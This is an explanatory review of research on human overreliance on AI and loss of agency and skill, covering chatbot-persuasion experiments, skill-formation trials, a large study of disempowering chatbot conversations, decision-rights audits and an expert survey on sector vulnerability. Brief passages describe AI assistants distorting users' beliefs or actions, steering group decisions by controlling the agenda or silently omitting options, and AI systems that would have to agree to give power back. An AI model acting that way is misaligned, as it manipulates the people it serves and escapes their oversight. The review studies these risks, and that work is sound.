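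In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of feedback separately. Participants answered 30 questions on subjects such as physics and probability, then discussed five of them with a chatbot and answered those again. The chatbot argued for the answer the experimenters had assigned. In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always challenged the student's first answer to a question the student felt unsure about.

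Jones and colleagues recorded first answers, so both rates can be calculated from their results. In the fifth conversation, students switched 76 per cent of the time when the chatbot was right (the correction rate) and 82 per cent of the time when it was wrong, which makes the retention rate only 18 per cent. The difference between 76 and 82 could easily be due to chance, so there is no sign that the students could tell a good argument from a bad one. Their accuracy changed little, from 51 to 47 per cent, because the chatbot was right about half the time and their first answers had been close to guesses.

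The students did learn from the chatbot's record. After four conversations in which it had been right, 95 per cent switched to its answer in the fifth, compared with 61 per cent after four in which it had been wrong. This learning disappeared without feedback. In four experiments by Jones and colleagues, people with feedback followed a reliable chatbot 67 per cent of the time and an unreliable one 21 per cent, while people without feedback followed the reliable one 38 per cent of the time and the unreliable one 48 per cent. These overall rates are probably lower than the fifth-conversation rates because two of the experiments ended on questions that participants felt sure about.

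Neither reliance rate covers people who decline to answer, which is often the right response for someone who doesn't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 people were asked six questions about small visual details in films. The researchers picked details that the AI almost always got wrong. In the first experiment, people without AI said "I don't know" to 36 per cent of the questions, while people who could consult it said so to 6 per cent. In another, access to the AI cut the share of correct answers from 28 to 10 per cent and raised average confidence from 30 to 76 out of 100.

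The advice affected participants even when they had not asked for it. When it appeared on the screen automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines, "I don't know" answers fell from 35 to 1 per cent. Financial stakes had a modest effect. Participants in some groups gained ten cents for a right answer and lost ten for a wrong one, so guessing made sense only if they thought they were more likely to be right than wrong. In the experiment that reminded them of this before every question, "I don't know" answers among people with AI rose from 2 to 8 per cent, still far below the 41 per cent among people without AI who faced the same stakes.

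Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain these results, since the advice was nearly always wrong, but the participants did not know that. The experimenters used a weaker model, Step 3.5 Flash. When they tried GPT-5.5 and other leading models, these often answered all but the hardest question correctly. Someone used to such models might reasonably expect an AI to know what colour a football shirt was. The participants may therefore have misjudged how accurate the AI was in general, which Guo and colleagues distinguish from ignoring signs that a particular answer was wrong.

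### Where the measures fail for chatbots

Researchers have not agreed on how to measure appropriate reliance, even in simple tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of the competing measures, finds little research on whether these measures are valid across domains. Their labels also conflict. When someone corrects a wrong answer after receiving correct AI advice, the change counts as "correct AI reliance" in one scheme and "beneficial over-reliance" in another.

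Overreliance is even harder to measure with chatbots. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) argues that the usual measures assume a single piece of advice that is either right or wrong, and that a person accepts or rejects. Suppose the housing officer uses a chatbot to write a decision letter. She asks for a summary of the file, corrects a date, asks for a draft and rewrites the ending. She never gives an answer of her own that a researcher could compare with the final one, and the chatbot's summary may already have shaped what she thinks the case is about. She may also accept its facts but reject its conclusion. And there is no list of correct answers for much of what people ask chatbots, such as whether to leave a job.

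Ibrahim and colleagues propose several replacements. Researchers could count the edits between the AI's draft and the final text, follow a person's reliance through a whole conversation, plant errors and see who catches them, or record whether users open the sources. Each measure captures something the two rates miss, but the number of edits is as ambiguous as an acceptance rate. An officer can save time by sending a correct draft unchanged, or polish every sentence and still leave a false figure in place. Planted errors avoid this problem because the researcher knows where the mistakes are.

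They also suggest judging reliance by its outcome, so that a person overrelies if she relies on a chatbot and does not achieve what she wanted. Researchers can use this definition to study questions without a correct answer, but it does not distinguish bad judgment from bad luck. A man who takes a job on a chatbot's sensible advice and loses it when the firm unexpectedly closes would count as having overrelied.

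Reports of real harm cannot show whether people have become more careless in relying on AI. Ibrahim and colleagues had three language models label 1,339 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI failures, and found that the number involving overreliance had grown as AI use spread. But that number leaves out cases where people relied on AI and nothing went wrong, or where the harm went unreported.

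### What laboratory tasks miss about real work

Shaw himself calls the puzzle experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map", according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. Most of these studies used students or people recruited online, who answered questions outside their own work. Experiments with doctors and public officials are closer to the decisions that matter, but harder to run.

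Feedback may be the most important difference. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they do not know, and that the results of following the advice may arrive late, have several possible causes or never become clear. If the housing officer wrongly stops a benefit and the claimant doesn't appeal, the officer will probably never learn of the mistake. The officer is then in a similar position to participants in the experiments without feedback, who followed an unreliable chatbot at least as often as a reliable one.

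AI advisers in laboratory experiments also make far more mistakes than most employers would tolerate. The advice was wrong about half the time in the experiments of Schemmer and colleagues and of Shaw and Nave. Researchers have a practical reason to use such advice, because the retention rate counts only cases in which the AI is wrong and the person is right. Only 20 of the officer's 200 claims were such cases, so her true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 20 to 60 per cent. If the model had erred on one claim in 100, her 200 claims would have included at most two.

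The high error rate in experiments could bias the results in either direction. People who encounter a mistake every few minutes have more reason to stay alert than those who encounter one a month, so experiments may understate overreliance at work. But participants who are used to better assistants may trust a rigged one more than it deserves, and a half-hour experiment gives them little time to learn that it is less reliable.

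The consequences of wrongly overriding an AI also differ. A participant in an experiment loses a few cents, while an officer may have to explain herself to her manager. Nobody asks her to justify agreeing with the model, and she may also have a queue of claimants waiting. An experiment that leaves out these pressures measures how people use advice when they have little reason to avoid disagreeing with it.

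A single session also cannot show how the officer's first answers change over time. Suppose that after two years with the model she has become worse at reading payslips, and gets only 120 of the 200 claims right before she sees the advice. Her retention rate could still be 40 per cent, because it excludes every claim she first gets wrong.

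## How to measure loss of agency and skill over time

People can lose skill and power over several years while their results on tests of single decisions barely change. Suppose the housing officer's unaided score falls from 150 to 120 claims out of 200. She and the model might now both be right on 110 claims, only the model on 60 and only the officer on 10. If she still accepts 85 per cent of the model's useful corrections and resists 40 per cent of its bad ones, her final score drops from 172 to 165. The office's results have fallen by only 4 per cent, although her own accuracy has fallen by a fifth.

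Such tests also start too late, after the researcher has fixed the question and the possible answers. They cannot show that officers used to have a third answer, such as paying a claimant while she looks for a missing document. They also cannot show how small changes add up. Policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux points out in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026) that each decision to delegate something to AI may make perfect sense, while millions of them together leave nobody really deciding anything.

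An organisation can track slow changes in agency and skill by auditing who holds which decision rights, asking people how much control they feel they have, and testing how well they perform without the AI. It needs all three measures because their results can move in opposite directions.

### Auditing decision rights

A decision-rights audit records who can choose the options, refuse the system, override it and appeal, first before the system arrives and then at intervals afterwards. For the housing office, it might look like this:

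| Right | Before the model | Two years later |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the options | Officers can pay, refuse, pay in part or wait for documents. | The screen offers "pay" and "stop". |
| Refuse the system | Claimants deal with an officer. | The model scores every claim, and nobody can opt out. |
| Override | Officers make the decision themselves. | Officers can depart from the score if a manager agrees. |
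| Appeal | A second officer rereads the file. | A second officer rereads the score. |

The auditor has to check practice as well as rules. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), which is about humanity permanently losing influence over civilisation, notes that people could keep formal authority after losing effective influence. The same can happen in one office when officers have the right to override the AI but no time to do so. Boudreaux suggests tracking how often people override the AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the AI handles.

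Override rates may fall over time because the model has improved or because officers have given up challenging its decisions. An auditor can find out which by submitting test claims with planted errors, filing a few test appeals, and recording whether anyone corrects the mistakes and how long it takes.

*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) describes a world that people can shape as one where they can set goals they endorse, detect when something undermines those goals, and correct course. The four rights cover setting goals and correcting course but not detection, so the audit should also check who would notice a problem and whether claimants know that a model scored them. The Stimson Center's *Don't Tread on Me* adds that AI-mediated decisions must remain under identifiable human authority, so the audit should name a specific person or post for each right, not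 just "the department".

The audit should also count gains in agency. If the old office took appeals only by telephone on weekday mornings, an online form lets claimants who work mornings use a right they could not use before. And if nobody had won an appeal in ten years, claimants had little agency to lose.

### Felt control

Asking people how much control they feel takes few resources, but the answers are easy to misread. The best-known experiments on felt control and generative AI appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025. *Research* (American Association for Physician Leadership), the researchers' own account, describes four studies in which more than 3,500 people did ordinary office tasks, such as writing Facebook posts and drafting emails. Some used ChatGPT for one task and then did another alone (Fortune, 2025), while others had no AI for either. Participants rated their control, motivation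 and boredom after each task, and independent judges scored the work.

ChatGPT improved people's work while they had it, but on the next task they did no better than people who had never used it, and sometimes slightly worse. Dataconomy (2025) reports that people felt more in control when they went back to working alone. But their intrinsic motivation fell by 11 per cent, according to Fortune, and their boredom rose by 20 per cent.

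The rise in felt control suggests that participants had felt less in charge while ChatGPT was helping. An employer who asked only about enjoyment would have missed this, because control and enjoyment moved in opposite directions. But the experiments used short one-off tasks, and people may feel differently about a tool they have used for a year. How managers divide the work probably matters too. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* warns that giving people a passive role in early creative tasks can lower both their satisfaction and the quality of their work, and that stronger writers may suffer more.

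People's sense of control is a weak guide to how much power they actually have. Boudreaux told RAND that losing agency might feel like "a convenience, a relief". An organisation should therefore worry most when its audit shows that rights are shrinking but its staff report no change.

### Performance without the AI

Researchers test what people can still do alone by taking the AI away and comparing its users with people who never had it. Shen and Tamkin (2026) did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* with 52 programmers who were new to Trio, a Python code library. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs with Trio, using instructions and web search. A randomly chosen half could also ask an assistant built on GPT-4o, which could write complete, correct solutions. Everyone then took a quiz without AI on Trio's concepts, reading code and finding errors.

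The programmers who had used AI scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (Cohen's *d* = 0.74), a difference of about 15 per cent of the marks, though Shen and Tamkin report it as 17 per cent. They were also not significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors, a skill that anyone supervising AI-written code will need. Shen and Tamkin attribute the gap partly to practice, since the median programmer without AI ran into three errors during the task and had to solve them, while the median programmer with AI ran into one.

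Some ways of using the assistant seemed to preserve learning. The four people who let it write everything scored 39 per cent on average and took 19.5 minutes. The seven who asked it only about concepts scored 65 per cent and took 22 minutes. The two who had it write the code and then questioned it about the result scored 86 per cent. But these groups are tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so the more curious programmers may have learned more however they used the assistant.

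In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, Goedecke questions whether the trial proves that AI makes people "slower and dumber", as some readers concluded. The trial supports the narrower claim that participants using AI learned less about an unfamiliar tool, Trio, in one sitting. None of the participants needed Trio for their jobs, and none lost a skill they already had. Shen and Tamkin expect larger losses with AI agents, which demand even less of the user, but they did not test any.

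A newer and larger set of trials tested a skill people already had. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments with 1,222 participants. In the first, participants were given 12 fraction problems, which some people solved with help from GPT-5, and then three more to solve without it. Those who had used AI solved 57 per cent of the last three, compared with 74 per cent for the others, and skipped nearly twice as many.

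Much of that gap may have come from how the researchers selected their data. They excluded anyone who had solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, and people with AI could meet that threshold without understanding fractions. After all exclusions, the group without AI had lost 43 of its 163 members and the group with AI six of 191. In the second experiment, Liu and colleagues corrected this by testing 667 people on easy fractions before any of them had AI. The gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to six (71 against 77 per cent). The difference in skipping, 10 against 7 per cent, was no longer statistically significant.

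The experiment probably measured missed practice more than lost ability, since people don't forget how to do fractions in fifteen minutes. The people without AI had just practised on eleven problems, while most of those with AI had mainly asked it for answers. Employers want to know what happens after years of missed practice, which researchers have begun to study among doctors and school pupils.

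The housing office could study it too, but would need a comparison group. Suppose its officers, tested without the model, score 150 out of 200 before it arrives and 152 two years later. Over the same period, officers at a similar branch that never got the model go from 150 to 164 through experience. The officers with the model have missed out on 12 claims' worth of improvement, which the office would not have discovered by testing only them. To make the branches comparable, the office could choose at random which ones get the model first.

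### Disempowerment in real conversations

Experiments with fractions and Facebook posts are weak evidence of how people use AI in their own lives. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study led from the AI company Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with the company's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They count a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically hers, or her actions do not fit her values. They could rarely tell from a transcript what someone valued or did next, so they mostly measured the potential for each kind of harm.

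The researchers used AI to classify the conversations. A small model first discarded irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each harm as none, mild, moderate or severe. A severe rating required, for example, a chatbot confirming delusions or a user handing over many decisions across different parts of her life. The system also grouped and summarised similar conversations so the researchers could study patterns without reading private chats.

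More than 95 per cent of the model's ratings came within one step of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-step scale, because a rater who always answered "mild" would fail it only on severe cases. The first filter also removed roughly a tenth of the conversations it should have kept. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are not precise estimates.

Severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. Severe potential to distort value judgments or actions was rarer. Moderate or severe potential for distortion of any kind appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1 per cent of those about software.

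The researchers also found signs of actual harm, with distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent of conversations and distorted actions in 0.018 per cent. Some users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had drafted, then returned with remarks such as "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may not return to say so.

Users gave conversations with disempowering potential more thumbs-up ratings than average, but ratings were well below average when there were signs that a user had already acted against their values. A company that trains its chatbot on immediate approval could therefore reward advice that people later regret. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, disempowering potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues cannot say why, but users may have grown more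 willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

The study by Sharma and colleagues analyzes individual conversations with one company's chatbot, so it cannot track how a person's dependence grows over months. It also mainly measures what Prunkl calls authenticity, and Sharma and colleagues distinguish disempowerment, as they define it, from diminished agency. A claimant who loses a benefit without appeal may never talk to a chatbot, so only an audit of the benefits office would identify her case.

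### How groups lose control

Whole societies could lose agency even if each person and company delegated sensibly and no AI system rebelled. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that economies, cultures and states serve human interests partly because they depend on human participation. As AI systems outcompete people at work and in making culture, people become less central to these institutions and less able to steer them. For instance, a government funded by income tax has a reason to keep its citizens healthy and employed. It would have less reason to do so if it were funded by taxes on automated companies.

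*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. This assumption is a weakness because mass unemployment or political conflict could also disrupt the companies that build AI. Sharma and colleagues suggest an earlier stage, in which people working with AI outcompete people working alone. If the output of these human-AI teams reflected human values poorly, important work could drift away from what people want while humans still had the jobs.

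Shared knowledge might decline in a similar way. The MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative describes an economic model in which people who get good answers from AI have less reason to learn, even though their learning maintains the knowledge everyone shares. In the model, modestly accurate AI can leave people better off, but very accurate AI leaves them worse off. This result is theoretical, and nobody has observed such a decline.

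Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, try to make collective loss of agency measurable using social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups decide. A decisive coalition is a set of members who can settle the outcome if they agree, and it is minimal if losing any one member would stop it from being decisive. Moon and Boudreaux propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

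Suppose five people set the housing office's policy by majority vote. Any three of them can settle a question, so there are ten minimal coalitions, all human. The committee could lose power through any of the three routes in the model.

If a five-member office automates the work of two members and abolishes their seats, any two of the remaining three can decide, so only three minimal coalitions are left. If two more members go, the last one decides everything alone. Moon and Boudreaux treat a single minimal coalition that is decisive for all choices as the end state of lost agency. Here that coalition is one person, so the other four have lost their power to a colleague.

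**AI systems as members.** The office keeps all five people and adds two AI systems with one vote each. A majority now takes four votes out of seven. The number of minimal coalitions rises from 10 to 35, but only five of them are entirely human. Three people who agree can no longer decide a vote without a fourth person or an AI system, and two people can outvote the other three if both systems vote with them.

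**AI control of the agenda.** The five people keep all the votes, and an AI assistant only plans the meeting. The committee can afford one new service. Two members prefer a helpline, then home visits, then evening opening. Two others prefer home visits, then evening opening, then the helpline. The fifth prefers evening opening, then the helpline, then home visits. If everyone votes sincerely, the helpline beats home visits by three votes to two, home visits beat evening opening by four to one, and evening opening beats the helpline by three to two.

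Whoever sets the order of votes can therefore choose the winner. If the committee first compares home visits with evening opening, home visits win that vote but lose the next one to the helpline. If it starts with the helpline and home visits, evening opening wins the final vote. If it starts with the helpline and evening opening, home visits win the final vote. The assistant has no vote, and all ten coalitions look the same as before. The assistant could also leave an option off the list, which Boudreaux considers the subtlest danger because people would not know what they had missed. The committee could detect this by reviewing a random sample of the options that the assistant rejected.

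The model is easiest to apply where formal rules determine who decides. In most offices, formal rules only partly determine this, since a junior analyst whose memos everyone follows may have more influence than the manager who signs them. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how new AI models would affect human decision-making. Boudreaux expects lost power to be hard to recover because people may no longer have the necessary skills and removing AI from many connected processes would be costly. AI systems in control would also have to agree to give power back.

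### The case for delegation

All of these measures can produce false alarms, because people have always handed over tasks and have often gained by it. Sharma and colleagues do not count it as disempowering when people lose the ability to navigate by the stars but gain satellite navigation. Patients let surgeons operate on them, and voters let representatives read the bills. Someone who did everything herself would have less control over her life, because she would have no time left for what she cares about.

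AI could extend this freedom to people who could never afford the secretaries, accountants and lawyers that the rich have long had, such as claimants who struggle alone with official letters. Boudreaux, who studies the erosion of agency, says that AI has in many ways increased his own, since he can now write apps and build simulations. He also sets out his own ideas before asking a model, because he suspects he would otherwise accept whatever it gave him.

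AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* describes a hypothetical legislature of millions of personal AI systems, each trained on one person's values and preferences. The systems could prompt their owners to vote directly on the issues they care about most. Voters may give up less political power this way than it seems, because they already leave almost every decision to a representative chosen from a short list. A proxy trained on a voter's views about buses and school meals might represent her better.

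But good delegation depends on conditions. A patient can get a second opinion, and voters can remove a representative. A political proxy that also selected its owner's news could gradually change the views it was supposed to represent, and she might go on approving of its votes. Researchers can test whether such conditions hold:

| Test | Result if delegation is harmless | Result if people have lost agency |
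|---|---|---|
| Switch the AI off for a week. | They do the task or find other help. | They can do neither. |
| Plant choices that contradict their stated wishes. | They notice and correct most of them. | They approve most of them. |
| Show them a sample of the options the AI left out. | They rarely prefer one. | They often prefer one. |
| Let some people refuse the AI. | They lose a little time or money. | They lose the job, benefit or service. |
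| Ask them months later, with the results in front of them. | They would delegate again. | They regret it, or cannot say who decided. |

A bad result on one test may be harmless. Someone who cannot do her own taxes still has plenty of control over them if she can change accountants. She is in a much worse position if she also misses errors planted in her return to test her, and every accountant uses the same software.

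### Personal agents as a test case

Personal agents are a good place to try these tests, because they buy things and write for people who could do both themselves. OpenAI launched its agents, called Dots, in September 2026 and opened them to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan on 2 December. According to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*, they can schedule meetings and arrange travel. Ortiz (2026) reports in *Dots opens up* that they can also sign in to websites with a user's stored passwords. US subscribers can approve purchases inside ChatGPT.

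OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* promises that the agents will "find ways to help before you ask". An agent might notice that a television its user bought now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once she approves. She gets back money she would probably never have claimed, and she can say no, so she seems to lose nothing.

In another of OpenAI's examples, which is less clear, an agent watches several websites for flats that match a user's budget and preferences. She still decides where to live, but only among the flats it shows her, so it has some of the agenda control in Moon and Boudreaux's model. But she may have more choice than before, because she could never have watched all those sites herself. To find out, a researcher could show her a random sample of the flats the agent rejected, and compare her shortlist with those of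 people searching alone.

Approval protects a user only if she reads what she approves. A researcher could, with her consent, occasionally insert a purchase from the wrong shop or at the wrong price among those she is asked to approve, and see whether she stops it. Regret about messages has to be measured later, because the people in Sharma's study who regretted theirs had already sent them. The researcher could ask users after a month which messages they would take back, and ask people without agents the same question about messages they wrote themselves.

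To measure loss of skill, researchers could recruit a few hundred people who want an AI agent, give one to half of them at random, and make the rest wait six months. Everyone would then compare two phone contracts and write a difficult letter without AI. The people with agents should also go a week without them, because someone who has let an agent hold her passwords and answer her landlord for six months may not know until then which of these jobs she can still take back.

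## How experts rate the exposure of each economic sector

Few organisations can run such tests on every AI system they use, so they need some idea of where to look first. The broadest guide is a survey by Saeri and colleagues, who asked 272 specialists in AI risk to rate how vulnerable 14 economic sectors are to 24 risks. Across all the risks combined, they rated information, finance and national security as the most vulnerable. The survey gives fairly good support to the common claim that health care is among the sectors most exposed to overreliance and loss of agency. It gives much less clear support to the same claim about education and public administration.

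### How the survey worked

The survey was a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing the others' answers and reasons. Panelists needed at least two years in a relevant role, such as a post at an AI research lab or a government AI agency, or at least three substantial publications on AI risk or governance. The panelists came from 37 countries.

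In September 2025, the experts gave their first ratings and could add written reasons. In October, the researchers showed them charts of everyone's ratings, with anonymous comments and summaries of them, and invited them to revise their own ratings. The researchers repeated this in November. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

The method lets people disagree with eminent colleagues anonymously, and some panelists did resist the majority view. One expert raised several ratings for overreliance after seeing others' low ratings, arguing that generative AI is so close to accurate that people gradually stop being suspicious of it. But the later questionnaires came pre-filled with each person's earlier answers, so an unchanged rating could reflect either conviction or a wish to finish the questionnaire.

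The experts rated only the risks they said they knew about, except in one question about their main concerns. Of these experts, 111 claimed expertise in overreliance and 127 in loss of agency. Both groups are fairly large for this survey, in which 34 people claimed to know about environmental harm and 163 about AI systems' lack of transparency.

### What a vulnerability score combines

The experts rated vulnerability from 1 ("not at all vulnerable") to 5 ("extremely vulnerable"). Saeri and colleagues defined vulnerability as exposure plus sensitivity. Exposure is how far people, operations and assets interact with AI systems or depend on them. Sensitivity is how much harm would follow, directly or indirectly, if the risk occurred.

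Each expert had to combine how much a sector relies on AI and how much harm a mistake could do into one number, so the same score can describe different situations. A delivery company may let AI plan every route, though a bad route wastes only an hour. A small clinic may use an AI system twice a month, on decisions where a mistake could kill someone. Both might reasonably be rated 3. The delivery company should make sure it can still plan routes when the system goes down, while the clinic should check every output.

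The definition is also ambiguous about whose harm counts, because Saeri and colleagues worded it for actors, such as users and developers, and a sector contains many actors with different interests. If a hospital wrongly discharges a patient on an AI system's advice, the patient may die, while the hospital may only lose a lawsuit. The panel seems to have counted harm to patients, since Saeri and colleagues explain health care's high ratings by the immediate human cost of medical AI failures. It is harder to tell whether the panel counted harm to the public when rating public administration. An expert who thought mainly of a benefits office, rather than its claimants, could have given a low score for loss of human agency, since the office loses little when claimants can no longer appeal.

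### When the experts counted as agreeing

Saeri and colleagues report the median rating, which is the middle one when all the ratings are put in order. They say the experts reached consensus if at least 90 per cent of ratings fell within one point of the median and more than 60 per cent fell exactly on it. Here are three invented sets of 20 ratings, all with a median of 4:

| | Set A | Set B | Set C |
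|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who chose 5 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Experts who chose 4 | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Experts who chose 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Experts who chose 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Within one point of the median | 95% | 100% | 85% |
| Exactly on the median | 65% | 55% | 65% |
| Consensus? | Yes | No | No |

Set C fails because three experts disagree sharply with the rest. Set B fails because too few experts chose the median rating of 4, although every rating is within one point of it.

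The study states this rule inconsistently. Its methods section requires more than 60 per cent on the median, but its supplement sets the threshold at 50 per cent, which set B would pass. A note to the supplement's sector chart mentions only the 90 per cent condition. The medians are the same whichever rule applies, but the presence or absence of a consensus mark on a particular rating deserves little weight.

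Consensus was most common at the ends of the scale. When the experts rated actors, they reached consensus on 81 per cent of the ratings with a median of 5, but on only 14 per cent of those with a median of 3. The scale itself may explain part of this difference. Two experts who agree that banks are in serious trouble but disagree about how serious may both choose 5, the highest rating, while two who differ by as much about hotels can choose 2 and 4.

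### What the panel said about each sector

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, used the same ratings to see whether federal documents address the sectors that experts consider most vulnerable. Their analysis and the original study together give these results:

| Sector | What it includes | How the experts rated it |
|---|---|---|
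| Information | Publishing, film, broadcasting, telecommunications, data processing | Among the highest overall, with medians of 4 to 5 for harms such as disinformation and loss of privacy |
| Finance and insurance | Banks, insurers, investment firms, payment processors | Among the highest overall, with a median of 5 on 17 of the 24 risks |
| National security | The armed forces | Among the highest overall, with medians of 4 to 5 for dangerous AI capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks |
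| Health care and social assistance | Hospitals, nursing homes, counselling, welfare services, childcare | A median of 4 for overreliance, loss of privacy and discrimination |
| Public administration | Courts, police, prisons, social service agencies, elected offices | A median above 4 on only three risks |
| Agriculture, mining, construction and manufacturing | Producers of physical goods | Lower, with medians of 2 to 3 |
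| Arts, entertainment and recreation | Theatres, museums, sports, casinos | Lower, with medians of 2 to 3 |
| Accommodation, food and other services | Hotels, restaurants, repair shops, religious and civic groups | Lower, with medians of 2 to 3 |

The remaining six sectors are education, professional services, scientific research, real estate, management and administrative support, and a group that combines trade, transport and utilities. The interactive chart on the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Vulnerability* page shows each sector's rating for each risk. Health care's exact score for overreliance is also worth checking there, because Saeri and colleagues give the score of 4 in a sentence that covers three risks.

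One expert argued that a sector is most at risk when it relies on AI for critical decisions and a failure would do widespread harm at once. Saeri and colleagues attribute the low ratings of hotels, farms and theatres to their lower use of AI. These ratings could go out of date quickly, because a hotel chain can put an AI agent in charge of bookings and staff rotas within months. The panel finished rating in November 2025, about ten months before OpenAI launched its personal agents.

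### Are health care, education and public administration the most exposed?

The overall ranking of sectors doesn't show which are most vulnerable to overreliance and loss of agency, because it averages ratings for all 24 risks. Suppose experts gave schools a 5 for these two risks and a 3 for everything else, and gave banks the reverse. Schools would average 3.2 and banks 4.8, even though schools were more vulnerable to both of these risks. Finance ranks high partly because of risks such as fraud and attacks on AI systems, and national security partly because of weapons and cyberattacks. Summaries that call information and finance "especially vulnerable", such as MIT Sloan's, are therefore little evidence of where people rely on AI too much.

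One panelist named these three areas when explaining why overreliance was a top concern. The panelist warned of a gradual erosion of judgment that "evolves silently" and becomes hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI, with cumulative effects "especially in healthcare, education, and governance". The argument is plausible, but it is one person's comment, and "governance" may refer more to political decision-making than to the daily work of a benefits office.

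The case for health care is the strongest of the three. Experts rated it 4 for overreliance, meaning "highly vulnerable", and Hung and colleagues report that experts rated health care, information, finance and national security far more vulnerable to multiple risks than the other sectors. Finance got a 5 on most risks, so a 4 does not make health care the most exposed sector.

Hung and colleagues report that experts rated public administration as less vulnerable than other sectors to most risks, but this may not hold for overreliance or loss of agency. The sector's median rating exceeded 4 on three risks, which the paper does not name, so either or both could be among them. If neither is, its median for each is 4 or lower, and its overreliance score could still match health care's 4. Because only three medians exceeded 4, experts seldom chose the top of the scale for government, but they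 could still have rated it "highly vulnerable" to many risks.

Neither paper's text discusses the education ratings for overreliance or loss of agency. The panelist's remark supports the claim, but the best reason to look closely at schools is the experiments on coding and fractions, which were separate from the survey. They suggest that people learn less when AI does the practice for them, and learning is the main purpose of school.

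Another reason to worry about all three areas, which a vulnerability score may miss, is that people often can't switch providers. Someone who dislikes how a bank uses AI can often move to another bank, but a patient in an emergency, a pupil at the only local school or a benefit claimant usually can't go elsewhere and so depends more on being able to contest a decision. The experts could have counted this as part of sensitivity, but the definition didn't require it.

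The MIT AI Risk Initiative interprets the results as showing that many sectors face overlapping risks as AI becomes part of important decisions, which is a more modest conclusion than a ranking. On that interpretation, a hospital and an insurer that both use AI to approve treatments have more in common than a hospital and a childcare centre, although the survey puts hospitals and childcare centres in the same sector.

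### Why overreliance ranked eighth for concern and twentieth for severity

The study ranked the 24 risks in two other ways. Overreliance came eighth when all the experts chose up to three risks that most concerned them, and twentieth when the experts on each risk estimated how severe its harms would be.

For severity, each expert spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible (1) to catastrophic (5), to show how likely each level was by 2030. The researchers then calculated an average. This can put a nearly certain, moderate harm below an uncertain but extreme one, as two invented forecasts show:

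| Level of harm | Nearly certain but moderate | Uncertain but extreme |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | 0% | 20% |
| 2. Minor | 20% | 10% |
| 3. Substantial | 60% | 15% |
| 4. Severe | 15% | 25% |
| 5. Catastrophic | 5% | 30% |
| Average severity | 3.05 | 3.35 |

An expert could reasonably choose the moderate harm as a top concern, because it will almost certainly happen. At least one panelist saw overreliance this way, and found negligible or minor harm "hard to envision" because people had already relied on AI too much. The panelist cited lawyers who had submitted court documents with invented references.

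The severity scale also poorly captures much of the harm that overreliance and loss of agency cause. Its ten kinds of harm include deaths, financial loss, discrimination, and damage to privacy, civil rights and democracy, but not loss of skill, emotional dependence or the loss of a chance to contest a decision. For example, no official could make an exception for the claimant whose benefit stopped because of an accurate score. An expert might well classify her loss as a minor inconvenience, since nobody died and the office paid what its rules required.

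It is also unclear whether the experts added up many small harms. Losses below $10,000 count as negligible, those from $10,000 to $1 million as minor, and those from $1 million to $100 million as substantial. If an office wrongly stops 1,000 benefits worth $5,000 each, each loss is negligible, but the total of $5 million is substantial. The experts were supposed to estimate harm over five years, which suggests adding the cases up. Yet the panelist who mentioned the lawyers supported the estimate by saying that a single case could easily cost $10,000. Experts who judged each case separately would have rated common, scattered harms as less severe than experts who added them up.

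The two rankings also come from different groups of experts. All 272 experts could name overreliance as a concern, but only those who said they knew about it rated its severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that some risks may stand out more to people who do not specialise in them, or that experts may have been weighing concerns that the scale does not fully capture. Researchers could test these explanations with the study's public data. If the specialists in overreliance chose it as a top concern as often as the other 161 experts did, the first explanation could not account for the gap.

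The five-year limit could explain the difference only if some experts ignored it when naming their concerns, because the question about concern also covered only 2025 to 2030. Skills and institutions can take longer than that to decline. One expert may have ignored the limit for loss of agency, choosing it partly because the next five years might offer the only chances to avoid the worst outcomes, whenever those outcomes arrive.

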